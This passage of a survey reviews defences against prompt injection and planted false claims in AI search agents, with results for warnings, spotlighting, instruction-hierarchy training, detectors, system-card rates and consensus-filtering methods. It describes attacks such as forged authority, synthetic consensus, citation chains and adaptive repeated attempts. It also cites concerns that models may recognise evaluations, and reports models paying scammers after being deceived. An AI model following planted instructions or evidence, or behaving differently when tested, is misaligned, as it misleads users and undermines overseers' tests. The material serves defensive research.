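| MiniMax-M2.7 | OpenClaw | 0.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 15.9 | 18.2 | 43.2 | 13.6 |

The same warning cut successful attacks by about a fifth on Gemini 3 Flash, a third on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and two thirds on MiniMax-M2.7. This fits Zhu's earlier finding that a general warning helped DeepSeek V4 Pro but made Qwen3.5-397B more likely to disclose a secret. An operator therefore has to retest a warning after switching models.

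With the warning, no hidden-text or snippet attack succeeded on any of the three models. Most of those attacks had rarely worked without it, but hidden evidence on Gemini 3 Flash fell from eight successes to none, which is a real improvement. Forged authority on the same model barely changed, going from 12 successes to 11. The citation chain succeeded once more than before, which could easily be chance.

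In a synthetic consensus attack, the attacker supplies three results that look independent. An agent could follow the warning's rule about independent sources and still accept the claim, because the warning gives it no new way to find out who controls a page. The warning still lowered the attack's success rate by 18 to 23 points on all three models, perhaps because it made them more suspicious in general. Even with the warning, Gemini 3 Flash endorsed the product more than half the time.

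A warning adds some text to each prompt and needs no second model, so it takes little extra compute. Chen and colleagues counted false rejections only in their separate test of agent skills, so it is unknown how many recommendations the warning loses.

### The software around the model

OpenClaw reduced the overall attack success rate on two models and raised it slightly on Gemini 3 Flash. The increase on Gemini 3 Flash was much larger for forged authority, which succeeded in 26 of 44 cases with OpenClaw and 12 of 44 on the plain agent, a difference of 31.8 percentage points. A gap of that size is unlikely to be due to chance, even though it is the largest of 18 comparisons. Forged authority became less effective on the other two models.

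OpenClaw's workspace includes its own instructions, tools, skills and plugins, and the researchers did not test which of these caused the increase. Until someone does, a good score for a model tested alone is weak evidence that a product built on it will resist injection.

The researchers also had to change OpenClaw to make the comparison possible. They started a new session for every question and told the assistant not to stay silent and to search. Without the instruction to search, Gemini 3 Flash searched in 29 percent of cases and MiniMax-M2.7 in 0.3 percent. An agent that doesn't search cannot read a planted page, so the unmodified assistant would have looked very safe simply because it rarely searched. The results in the table are for an OpenClaw that searches at least 99 percent of the time, which a normal installation may not do.

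### Marking retrieved text as untrusted

In 2024, Microsoft researchers introduced spotlighting, which changes the appearance of retrieved text so that the model can tell which words a warning applies to. Before the model reads the text, the software puts boundaries around it, inserts a special mark throughout it, or encodes all of it. The system prompt explains the change and tells the model never to follow instructions in text that has it. Marks throughout the text give the model a continuous reminder, rather than one only at the edges. Encoding distinguishes the retrieved text most clearly, but it works only if the model can decode the text reliably.

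The Microsoft team reported that spotlighting cut attack success on older GPT models from more than 50 percent to less than 2 percent. In Zhu's 2026 tests, marking documents as untrusted stopped most forged labels on DeepSeek V4 Pro, but stricter separation still failed on several other models. Microsoft still uses spotlighting as one of several layers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. The others include hardened system prompts and a detector called Prompt Shields.

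In *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) tested a related method as part of a larger defence. Their software screens the user's message with a list of patterns and a classifier. When it assembles the prompt, it ranks each part by origin so that retrieved text cannot override the operator's policy. It then checks the answer for policy violations and signs that the model has drifted from its task.

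On 5,080 harmless and hostile samples, the complete system cut the average attack success rate across GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B from 71.4 to 11.3 percent. It wrongly flagged 4.8 percent of harmless samples and added a median delay of 61.2 milliseconds. The best single-stage defence left the attack success rate at 38.6 percent, so the larger reduction depends on combining defences at different stages.

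The figures combine attacks in the user's message with attacks in retrieved documents, and the screen on the user's message cannot stop an attack planted in a web page. Ahmed and colleagues count an attack as successful if the model abandons its instructions, leaks confidential text or produces something content moderation would flag, so a false claim that a kettle won a safety award would probably not count.

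### Training models to rank instructions

Labels and warnings work only if the model follows them, and developers can train for that directly. In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed the instruction hierarchy, which trains a model on examples containing instructions from sources of different rank, such as the operator, the user and a web page. When two instructions conflict, the correct answer in the example follows the higher-ranked source. The model may still follow a lower-ranked instruction that is compatible with the user's task.

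StruQ, from the same year, separates instructions from data more strictly. Software puts the request and the retrieved text in separate fields set off by reserved markers, which it removes from any outside text. Developers then train the model on examples in which the data field contains commands but the answer responds only to the request. Ahmed and colleagues point out that such markers may give little protection to a model without this training.

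SecAlign trains a model on pairs of answers to the same input, which contains a planted command. In one answer the model carries out the user's request, and in the other it follows the planted command. Training makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely. Meta released open models trained this way in 2025.

Developers also use automated attackers to produce harder examples than people would write by hand. Google reports that training on adversarial data significantly improved Gemini 2.5's resistance to indirect injection. OpenAI trained an attacking model called GPT-Red by self-play, in which a model improves by competing against other models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that, after an August 2026 update, GPT-Red's direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 0.05 percent of the time, and instructions hidden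 in emails, web pages, files and tool responses succeeded 3.77 percent.

The two rates come from different tests, so the difference between them doesn't prove that web text is harder to resist than a hostile user. But it is a reason not to treat a very low rate for direct attacks as evidence that a search agent is safe.

Training a model to ignore injected instructions adds no delay to its answers, but an operator who uses a closed model has to rely on its developer to do the training. A model that learns to ignore every instruction in retrieved text also can't carry out the steps in a document when a user wants it to. The training doesn't help a model recognize false statements of fact either.

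### Screening passages before the model reads them

Another program can inspect each retrieved passage and block suspicious ones. The detector in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) has about half a billion parameters and reads the user's question together with the passage. It writes a short explanation, then labels the passage safe, suspicious or a malicious instruction. The question helps because a sentence about deleting earlier output is normal in a disk-utility manual but out of place in a news story.

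A larger model wrote 5,233 examples for training and testing. A second model, from a different family, relabelled them without seeing the original labels. The two models agreed on 95 percent of the examples, and Rai trained the detector only on examples where they agreed. The table compares it with other detectors on 659 examples kept out of training. The last column covers 120 pairs of passages in which the same sentence is harmless in one and an attack in the other.

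| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless passages flagged | Pairs with both labels right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rai's detector | 99.4% | 2.6% | 75.0% |
| ProtectAI DeBERTa | 88.8% | 7.0% | 54.2% |
| Prompt-Guard-86M | 90.0% | 69.0% | 9.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 43.7% | 45.9% | 26.7% |
| Pattern matching | 68.8% | 12.9% | 17.5% |
| Rai's detector before training | 11.6% | 5.9% | 11.7% |

The share of attacks a detector catches means little by itself. Prompt-Guard caught 90 percent of them but also flagged more than two thirds of the harmless passages, many of which contained ordinary instructions.

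The comparison is biased in favour of Rai's detector. The same model wrote its training and test examples, and some attack templates appear in both. Rai's detector also saw the question, while the four other products and filters saw only the passage, and one of them, Llama Guard, is a general safety filter. Without the question, Rai's detector still caught 98.7 percent of attacks and flagged 3.8 percent of harmless passages, so most of its advantage must come from training on examples similar to those in the test.

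Even a false alarm rate of 2.6 percent adds up. If a system retrieves five harmless passages per question and errors are independent, the chance of losing at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 0.026)^5 ≈ 12 percent

Real injections are also rare. Khodayari and colleagues found them on about one page in 124,000. At that rate, the detector would wrongly flag about 3,200 harmless pages for each page with an injection. Their count was a lower bound, and real pages may cause more or fewer false alarms than Rai's examples. Even so, an operator who blocks flagged passages will mostly block legitimate text. Having a person review them instead would take a lot of work.

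The detector took a median of 404 milliseconds to handle a single request, or 293 with faster serving software, and most of that time went to writing its explanation. Rai had aimed for less than 100 milliseconds. Checking many passages at once reduced the average to 37 milliseconds per passage, although that measures throughput rather than how long one user waits.

Rai then tried the detector on 300 planted passages from *PoisonedRAG*, which contain false answers but no commands. It caught two of them (0.7 percent). The same model had caught 14.3 percent before it was trained to recognise commands, so the training apparently made it less likely to flag text without them. Rai reasonably regards false facts as outside the detector's purpose, but an operator who sees only the 99.4 percent figure could easily assume that it covers them.

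A text detector also depends on receiving the payload as readable text. In *Hiding in Plain Floats*, Sinha and Chavan found that text-only detectors missed most attacks that carried the payload in another form.

### What the developers' own tests show

Anthropic and OpenAI publish injection results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany their models. The table gives recent figures for indirect attacks.

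| Model | Test | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent with Anthropic's safeguards, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, one attempt | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect tests | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI's indirect tests | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI's indirect tests | 2.94% |

The browser result comes from The Decoder. Anthropic, Gray Swan (a security company), and the British and American government AI testing institutes created the benchmark. According to TechFeed, it contains 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios that involve coding, using tools or operating a graphical interface. Claude Opus 4.8, the previous model in the series, had a rate of 5.5 percent after 15 attempts. The Anthropic and OpenAI rows are not comparable because the attacks and tasks are different.

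Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test, but that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic has since released another model, announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so these results do not cover its newest one.

Google's detailed account, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), is older. It covers Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini models that use tools to read a person's data. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (April 2026), Gavish wrote for Google's security team that indirect injection is not a problem that developers solve and then move on from. Gavish describes the company's approach but gives no current rate to compare with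 the others.

All of these tests use commands. OpenAI and Google both define an indirect attack as malicious instructions in outside material, and none of the figures measures whether a forged institute or several planted reviews can mislead a model. The finding that Claude Opus 5 resists 98 percent of attacks after 15 attempts is therefore almost no help in judging whether shoppers can trust its product advice.

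Safeguards outside the model can also account for much of a good score. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent, reported by VentureBeat, 31.5 percent of injection attempts succeeded without the extra safeguards and 0.5 percent with them. Another company that builds a browser agent on the same model may not have those safeguards.

### Why fixed attacks overstate protection

In a static test, researchers write a fixed set of attacks, run them against each defence and report how many succeed. The attacks may resemble the defence's training data, as in Rai's test, or the developer may already have known about them. For example, according to VentureBeat, OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. A real attacker, by contrast, can change an attack that fails and try again.

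Repeated attempts alone make a large difference. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack on that model succeeded 4.7 percent of the time. If attempts were independent, the success rate would be 38 percent after ten attempts and 99 percent after 100. The measured rates were 33.6 and 63 percent, so attempts are not independent, and some situations seem to remain safe however often the attacker tries. Still, the single-attempt rate alone badly understates what a persistent attacker could do. On the same benchmark, rates for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 were as high as 92 percent.

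Safeguards reduced but did not remove this problem on the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reports that the first injection attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time when the model operated a graphical interface. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

An adaptive attacker uses each failure to improve the next attempt. Google DeepMind built an automated system to attack Gemini in this way. The company's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) reports in general terms that defences such as spotlighting worked well against basic attacks but became much less effective once the attacks could adapt to them. Training Gemini 2.5 on the successful attacks made it more resistant without much loss on normal tasks, although the company says that no model is completely immune. The main reason to doubt the early results for spotlighting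 is that a defence that stops nearly every attack on a list may still fail against attacks designed to get around it.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an ASR of zero in SearchGEO, but in Anthropic's browser test, 50.7 percent of attempts against it succeeded when it had no safeguards. The tasks differ, so stronger attacks don't explain the whole gap, but the zero in SearchGEO doesn't mean that the model is immune to injection.

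Chen and colleagues also used the same planted pages with and without their warning. The 6.1 percent rate on MiniMax-M2.7 therefore measures how the warning performs against an attacker who does not know about it. An attacker who knew about the warning could revise the pages to meet its conditions, and nobody has measured how much of the protection would remain.

Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test. OpenAI cautions in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere, and asks readers to consider the evidence that the model can recognise evaluations. Those tests cover more than prompt injection, but the same caution applies to a prompt injection test that records no successful attacks.

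Adaptive tests can overestimate the risk on the open web, because a laboratory attacker sees the result of every attempt immediately, while someone who publishes a page has to wait for a search engine to find it and may never learn what the agent told its user. But anyone can query a public AI search product, and one page can reach many people. If a command worked on only 0.2 percent of the agents that read it, 10,000 visits would still produce about 20 successes.

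### What limits on permissions can and cannot do

Some commands will probably succeed, so operators can also limit what an agent can do. They can let it read email but not send any, set a spending limit, or require the user's approval before a payment. Software outside the model enforces these limits, so they work even when the model accepts the command. In Zscaler's test of a live payment scam, the four models that paid had no spending limit. A limit of zero would have stopped the payments, though the models would have been just as easy to fool.

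Microsoft's FIDES makes such limits depend on what the agent has read. It labels data by how far the system trusts it and tracks those labels as the agent works. Fixed rules can then block a sensitive action if untrusted data could have influenced it. PYMNTS describes this as a deterministic way to prevent indirect injection, meaning that the protection does not depend on the model's judgment. The operator still has to write good rules, and strict ones make the agent less useful. For example, a travel assistant that is not allowed to act on information from a website cannot book a flight it found there.

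Asking the user to approve each action keeps more of the agent's abilities but depends on the user noticing a problem. Anthropic asked users of its Cowork assistant to watch for such problems, and VentureBeat quotes Willison as objecting that it is not fair to tell ordinary users to look out for suspicious actions.

None of these limits corrects a misleading answer. A search agent that can only read pages and write text has very few permissions, but it can still recommend the wrong medicine or password manager. Taking away access to email or money would change nothing in SearchGEO's main experiment, because the attack only needs the agent to write a misleading answer that the user believes.

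Such a sentence can still lead to a harmful action. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, gave users the command to install an invented skill. An operator could forbid the agent to install software and leave that decision to the user, but the user would then be relying on a recommendation based on the attacker's pages.

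## Can a system check the evidence and not only the instructions?

A false claim that contains no command can look exactly like useful information. To catch it, a system has to check more than the claim, such as whether other passages agree, who published them, whether the publishers are independent, and which source led to the answer. Researchers have built defences on some of these checks, but have tested those defences mostly on questions with one short correct answer.

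### Answering from each passage separately

In ordinary RAG, the model reads all the passages together, so one planted passage can affect how it uses the rest. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which splits the passages into groups, has the model answer the question from each group alone, and then combines the answers. A planted passage can therefore corrupt only the answer from its own group.

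Combining the answers is difficult because models can word the same answer in many ways. One version of RobustRAG counts keywords, and each answer can add at most one to a keyword's count. The model then writes the final answer from the most common keywords without seeing the passages again. Another version combines the model's probabilities for each next token, which always lie between 0 and 1. This limits how far a corrupted group can move the total.

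This design allows a guarantee. Xiang and colleagues call a defence τ-robust for a question if

M(r′, a) ≥ τ for every answer r′ that the attacker could cause

where a is the correct answer and M scores the quality of r′. The attacker may plant up to k′ passages, with any content and at any rank, and knows the defence, the model and the question. For factual questions, M is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so τ = 1 means that no choice of k′ passages can make the answer wrong. An ASR, by contrast, covers only the attacks that somebody tried.

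On RealtimeQA, a collection of questions about current events, RobustRAG answered 71 percent correctly without an attack, and the guarantee covered 38 percent of all questions. Ordinary RAG answered 69 percent correctly and had no guarantee. RobustRAG lost no accuracy in this test, but the guarantee covered only about half of its correct answers. Against actual planted claims and commands, it cut the ASR from over 90 percent to about 10 percent. The models were Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, all now old, and most tests assumed a small number of planted passages, such as one in ten.

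### One corrupted passage, then three

Suppose someone asks whether a heater has a safety recall, and it does. The system retrieves five passages and gets a yes-or-no answer from each. If an attacker has planted one denial, the correct answer wins by four votes to one. If the attacker has planted three, the wrong answer wins by three to two. When every honest passage leads to the correct answer, a majority vote over k passages works as long as

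k − k′ > k′, which means k′ < k/2

A system that takes a vote across five passages can withstand two planted ones. Synthetic consensus defeats it because the attacker fakes the agreement that the vote measures.

Voting may even do worse than ordinary RAG in this case, because the model reads each passage separately and can't compare them. When a model reads all five passages together, it can detect that they conflict or that three of them look coordinated, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 often did in SearchGEO.

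The limit is often lower than half, because some honest passages don't help answer the question. Xiang and colleagues point out that the useful passages have to outnumber the malicious ones. SearchGEO's consensus attack used three of ten results, but those three would win a vote if only two of the other seven addressed the question.

Product recommendations are even harder. If three honest reviewers prefer three different heaters and two planted pages recommend a fourth, the attacker's heater gets the most votes with only two of the five passages.

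*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) replaces the vote with a search for the largest set of passages that do not contradict one another. The model answers from each passage separately, and a second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. If two sets are equally large, the system uses the one with higher-ranked passages. The main model then reads the chosen passages together, which preserves more detail than a list of keywords.

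If the recall example had three planted pages, this method would select them and keep the two correct pages from the model. It would also select the planted pair in the product example if the checker treated different recommendations as contradictions.

Shen and colleagues prove that a perfect contradiction checker would let the system keep exactly the honest passages whenever the attacker controls less than half of all passages. Their proof for an imperfect checker covers attackers who control up to one fifth of the passages, and it requires low error rates and a large enough number of passages. It therefore offers little assurance for a system that retrieves only five. Their checker was about 91 percent accurate on an ordinary benchmark and 70 percent accurate on one designed to be difficult.

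Later work still tends to assume that planted passages are a minority. *PRA-RAG* (2026) repeatedly samples three of eight retrieved passages and combines the model's internal representations of them. By default, its tests plant one of the eight passages (20 percent, rounded down).

AstuteRAG, which *RAGSentinel* (2026) uses for comparison, also prompts the model for what it learned in training and compares that with the passages. This could produce a correct answer even if most of the passages are false, but it can't help much with a product that appeared after the model was trained.

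### Giving some sources more weight

A system could count a hospital's page for more than an anonymous post. The score of an answer y is then

score(y) = Σ wᵢ, over the passages that lead to y

where wᵢ is the weight of passage i. Suppose the two honest passages about the heater have weights of 0.7 and 0.5, and the three planted forum posts have 0.2 each. The correct answer wins by 1.2 to 0.6, although it would lose a plain vote.

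Now suppose the attacker puts the name of an invented safety institute on one planted page, and the system raises that page's weight to 0.9. The wrong answer wins 1.3 to 1.2. Against four honest posts weighted 0.2 each, that page alone would win 0.9 to 0.8. An unweighted vote would have rejected its claim four to one, so weighting has made the user less safe here.

The method therefore depends on weights that an attacker can't easily raise. Shen and colleagues use search rank because search engines have fought manipulation for more than two decades. They assume high positions are harder to corrupt than low ones. Xiang and colleagues ignore rank and timestamps because attackers can manipulate both. Rank is probably a reasonable signal for a popular question that many established sites answer, but a poor one for an unfamiliar product. Shen and colleagues also mention citation counts as a possible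 weight, but a simple count would reward an attacker whose pages cite one another.

*When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) has the model that writes the answer also weigh the search results. Before choosing citations, the model marks each result as usable evidence, a fallback or one to leave out. It may use only the text of the results, which a forger controls, and a supplied library of experience. Models may also judge that text badly, since Schuster and colleagues found that the models they tested preferred government agencies that did not exist.

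### Filtering search spam

Search companies can try to keep manipulative pages from reaching the model. *Google’s AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google's spam policies now explicitly cover attempts to manipulate AI answers. A BBC investigation had found that misleading web content could influence Google's AI Overviews and other major chatbots.

Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *SearchInject*, most of whom work at Google, tested a filter that gives each retrieved page a risk score:

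s = σ(b + β₁r + β₂a + β₃i + β₄ar + β₅ir)

Here r is the page's relevance, a measures signs of search spam such as repeated terms and copied text, and i is the likelihood that the page contains instructions. The products ar and ir let a and i count differently on highly relevant pages. The system learns b and the β weights in training, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The system withholds pages that score above a threshold and replaces them with the next results.

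The test used 5,183 scientific abstracts, 300 questions and four kinds of manipulated page. With keyword search, the planted page reached the top ten in 94.1 percent of cases without the filter and 15.8 percent with it. Two other retrievers showed similar reductions. The filter withheld 0.59 to 0.65 percent of harmless results and barely changed ranking quality.

However, every planted page contained an instruction, so these figures don't apply to pages with only false claims. The closest result comes from a version that used spam signs without the instruction detector. It let through about as few planted pages as the full filter (14.4 percent on average), but it lowered ranking quality by 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the full filter lowered it by 0.001. An operator who relied on spam signs to catch false claims might therefore lose many useful results.

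The experiment also shows only that fewer planted pages reached the model. In a follow-up with 104 attacks on Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, Zhou and colleagues could not confirm that any attack succeeded, even without the filter, so they could not measure whether the filter reduced the attack success rate. Their attackers did not adapt to the defence either.

*Semantic Chameleon* reports a simpler change: ranking documents by keywords as well as embeddings. The attack worked only if the system retrieved two planted documents together. In a collection of security questions and answers, this happened in 19 of 50 attacks with embeddings alone and in none with the mixed ranking. Attackers who optimised for both keywords and embeddings succeeded 20 to 44 percent of the time. In a Wikipedia sample, the mixed ranking returned both documents in all 25 attacks, so its protection depends heavily on the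 collection.

### Finding groups of planted documents

An operator who controls a document store can search it for synthetic consensus before anyone asks a question. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanBase*, use the fact that documents planted for the same question tend to be unusually similar. Their software connects each document to the ten with the closest embeddings, then discards every connection whose similarity is not above

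τ = μ + zσ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a sample of the similarities and z is normally 2.5. It deletes any group of at least three documents that all remain connected to one another. Because the method doesn't look for instructions, it can detect planted claims that contain none.

The table gives averages over six document collections, in percent. Both attacks are versions of PoisonedRAG, and in one the attacker has full access to the retriever. Recall is the share of relevant documents that the system retrieves. The last column uses questions about honest documents that at least one detector had wrongly flagged.

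| Defence | ASR, no retriever access | ASR, retriever access | Recall, ordinary questions | Recall, questions about flagged documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 58.3 | 53.9 | 93.8 |
| Meta SecAlign | 39.8 | 43.0 | 53.9 | 93.8 |
| TrustRAG | 10.2 | 10.7 | 44.5 | 64.1 |
| PromptGuard | 18.5 | 26.5 | 48.9 | 10.3 |
| CleanBase | 8.3 | 29.5 | 53.6 | 85.0 |

Training a model to resist injected commands gave limited protection against planted false claims. Meta SecAlign cut the attack success rate from 84.5 to 30.7 percent for simple injected commands, but only from 52.7 to 39.8 percent for planted false claims. TrustRAG, which filters retrieved passages and compares them with the model's own knowledge, stopped more attacks but also removed many useful documents.

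CleanBase wrongly deleted 1.9 percent of honest documents on average, and 1.8 percent on Natural Questions, or about 48,000 of its 2.68 million documents. The deletions had little effect on answers to ordinary questions because other documents contained the same information, but a company could lose the only copy of something important. Jin and colleagues also found almost no loss of answer accuracy, but they measured accuracy by the similarity between the embeddings of each answer and a reference answer, so an answer with one wrong number could still score well.

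CleanBase looks for groups of three similar documents, so an attacker can avoid it by planting only one or two per question. The attack then succeeds less often. On financial questions, planting two documents instead of five lowered the attack success rate (ASR) without a defence from 42 to 29 percent. Attackers can also avoid detection by making the documents less alike. With Llama 2 answering, an attacker who knew both the defence and the RAG system got 96.1 percent of the documents past CleanBase. The ASR was 37.3 percent with CleanBase and 38.7 percent without it. For an attacker who only had another model reword the documents, the ASR was 20.0 percent.

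Jin and colleagues also tested ReliabilityRAG against simple injected commands on Natural Questions. It lowered the attack success rate only from 95 to 85 percent and reduced recall on ordinary questions from 48.4 to 41.1 percent. Without a defense, nearly all the retrieved documents were planted, far more than ReliabilityRAG's guarantee allows. ReliabilityRAG also took 163 seconds per question, compared with 8.4 for an ordinary retriever. CleanBase does its work before the system goes into use, but someone running a search agent on the open web can't clean the whole web in advance.

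### Tracing claims to their origin

Similar wording is only indirect evidence that pages have a common source. Honest publishers reprint the same news story, and one attacker can write in several styles. A provenance record would be more direct evidence. For example, a publisher could sign each page with a cryptographic key so that software could check who published it and whether anyone had changed it. This could expose a page that falsely claims to come from a real ministry. But an invented institute can also sign its pages, and a valid signature doesn't show that a page's claims are true.

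A test of independence would check whether several pages share an owner, perhaps through registration records, hosting or copied text. In the recall example, three planted pages with one owner would count as one vote, and the correct answer would win by two to one. The test would fail if the attacker hid the common ownership.

CleanBase is a tested form of this idea that relies on similarity alone. Jin and colleagues propose adapting the methods social networks use to find groups of fake accounts, but leave this to future work. Zhou and colleagues suggest that provenance and information about clusters of duplicates may help their filter, but did not test either.

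A citation-chain check would follow references back to where a claim began and count origins instead of pages, so the three pages in SearchGEO's citation chain would count as one source. RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG don't make this check and would count the pages as three separate sources. An attacker could avoid the check by removing the references, which would turn the citation chain into ordinary synthetic consensus. Systems that check citation chains would therefore also need independence tests.

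### When the citation names the wrong source

The citations in an AI answer can also mislead users about where a claim came from. *CiteShade* (Guo, 2026) studies attacks in which a planted page leads a model to give a false answer and credit it to a trusted page that doesn't support it. The attacker controls one of three sources, and at least one of the others still supports the correct answer. Guo tested six small open models on 100 questions from each of two collections.

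On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an attack that contained no commands raised the share of answers containing the attacker's claim from 1 to 68 percent in one collection. In 13 of the 100 cases, the model also credited the trusted page. Guo then removed each source in turn and found that the planted page was the main influence in only five of those 13. False answers were much more common than false citations on this model. Gemma-4-E4B credited a false answer to the trusted page more often, in 64 percent of cases.

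The usual check is whether the cited page supports the claim. A strict version that used another language model rejected 59 percent of the citations in answers written without an attack, which would make it impractical.

Guo's counterfactual defence instead tests which source changed the answer. It removes each source i and calculates its influence:

Δᵢ = KL(P(answer | all sources) ‖ P(answer | all sources except i))

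KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the model's probabilities change. The defence then compares the most influential source with the cited one:

Gap = max Δᵢ − Δ(cited source)

The gap is zero when the cited source had the most influence. If the gap exceeds a threshold, the system removes the most influential source and answers again.

On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, this cut false answers credited to the trusted page from 13 to 7 percent for the attack without commands, and from 13 to 3 percent for an attack with commands. It wrongly flagged 15.2 percent of answers with citations in the first case and 6.4 percent in the second. Guo measured no loss of accuracy on clean questions, 46 percent of which the model still answered correctly. With three sources, the full check requires four runs of the model.

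The defence did not transfer well to models that cite more often. Even without an attack, models such as Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini often cited a source that was not the most influential one. Keeping the original threshold caused false alarms in 28 to 45 percent of cases, and recalibrating it for these models left the defence unable to catch the attacks. An attacker who knew about the defence also did better on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, where 12 percent of answers were still both false and credited to the trusted page.

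Even when it works, the defence checks only the citation, not whether the claim is true. If a model openly credits the planted page, the gap is zero and the defence misses the false answer. Synthetic consensus is another problem, because removing one of three agreeing pages may barely change the answer. Guo acknowledges that testing sources one at a time is less reliable when several jointly produce an answer.

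### What a low attack success rate conceals

A defence can prevent some false answers and cause others. To measure both, Dahal and Xiong ran the same questions with and without planted passages, and with and without each defence. They define the net benefit under attack as

N = P − J

where P is the share of questions on which the defence removes the attacker's answer and J is the share on which it introduces that answer.

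In a test of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 100 HotpotQA questions, each with one planted passage, a defence adapted from RobustRAG removed the attacker's answer from 15 replies and introduced it in 15 others. A defence adapted from TrustRAG removed it from 20 and introduced it in 20 others. These counts came from string matching. When the researchers read the 40 changed TrustRAG replies, they confirmed 16 of the removals but only six of the introductions. In the other 14 apparent introductions, the model mentioned the false answer but questioned or rejected it.

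A simple instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence backfired. The share of responses judged to endorse the attacker's answer rose from 35 to 61 percent on HotpotQA and from 42 to 55 percent on Natural Questions. The model may have treated the planted passage as the reliable one, but the experiment didn't test why the share rose.

Dahal and Xiong also removed passages to find out what had caused each false answer. With five passages planted per question on Natural Questions, the attacker's answer appeared in 92 of 100 replies, including 90 where it had not appeared in the clean run. Removing all the planted passages eliminated it from 87 of those 90. In 91 of the 92 cases, at least one planted passage could produce the false answer without the other four, so an attacker who plants only one or two to avoid CleanBase can still succeed.

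Detectors that look for unusual retrieval scores have the opposite weakness. On HotpotQA, two such detectors caught 59 of 60 successful attacks that used one planted passage but none of the 96 that used five. A single planted passage's score stands out, but when planted passages fill the results, their scores look normal beside one another. Combining these detectors with CleanBase might cover both cases, although on Natural Questions the detectors caught only about half of the attacks even with one planted passage.

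It is much less certain how many correct answers are lost with these defences. For the adapted RobustRAG, GPT-4o-mini graded 200 answers to clean questions from Natural Questions. Of the 92 that had been correct without a defence, 56 were still correct, 17 had become wrong, and 19 were graded as undecided. For TrustRAG, 139 of the 200 answers were graded as undecided. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o-mini's verdict on correctness in only 50 of 98 cases, counting undecided verdicts as disagreements. TrustRAG's low rate of endorsed falsehoods could therefore come partly from answers that are too vague to be useful.
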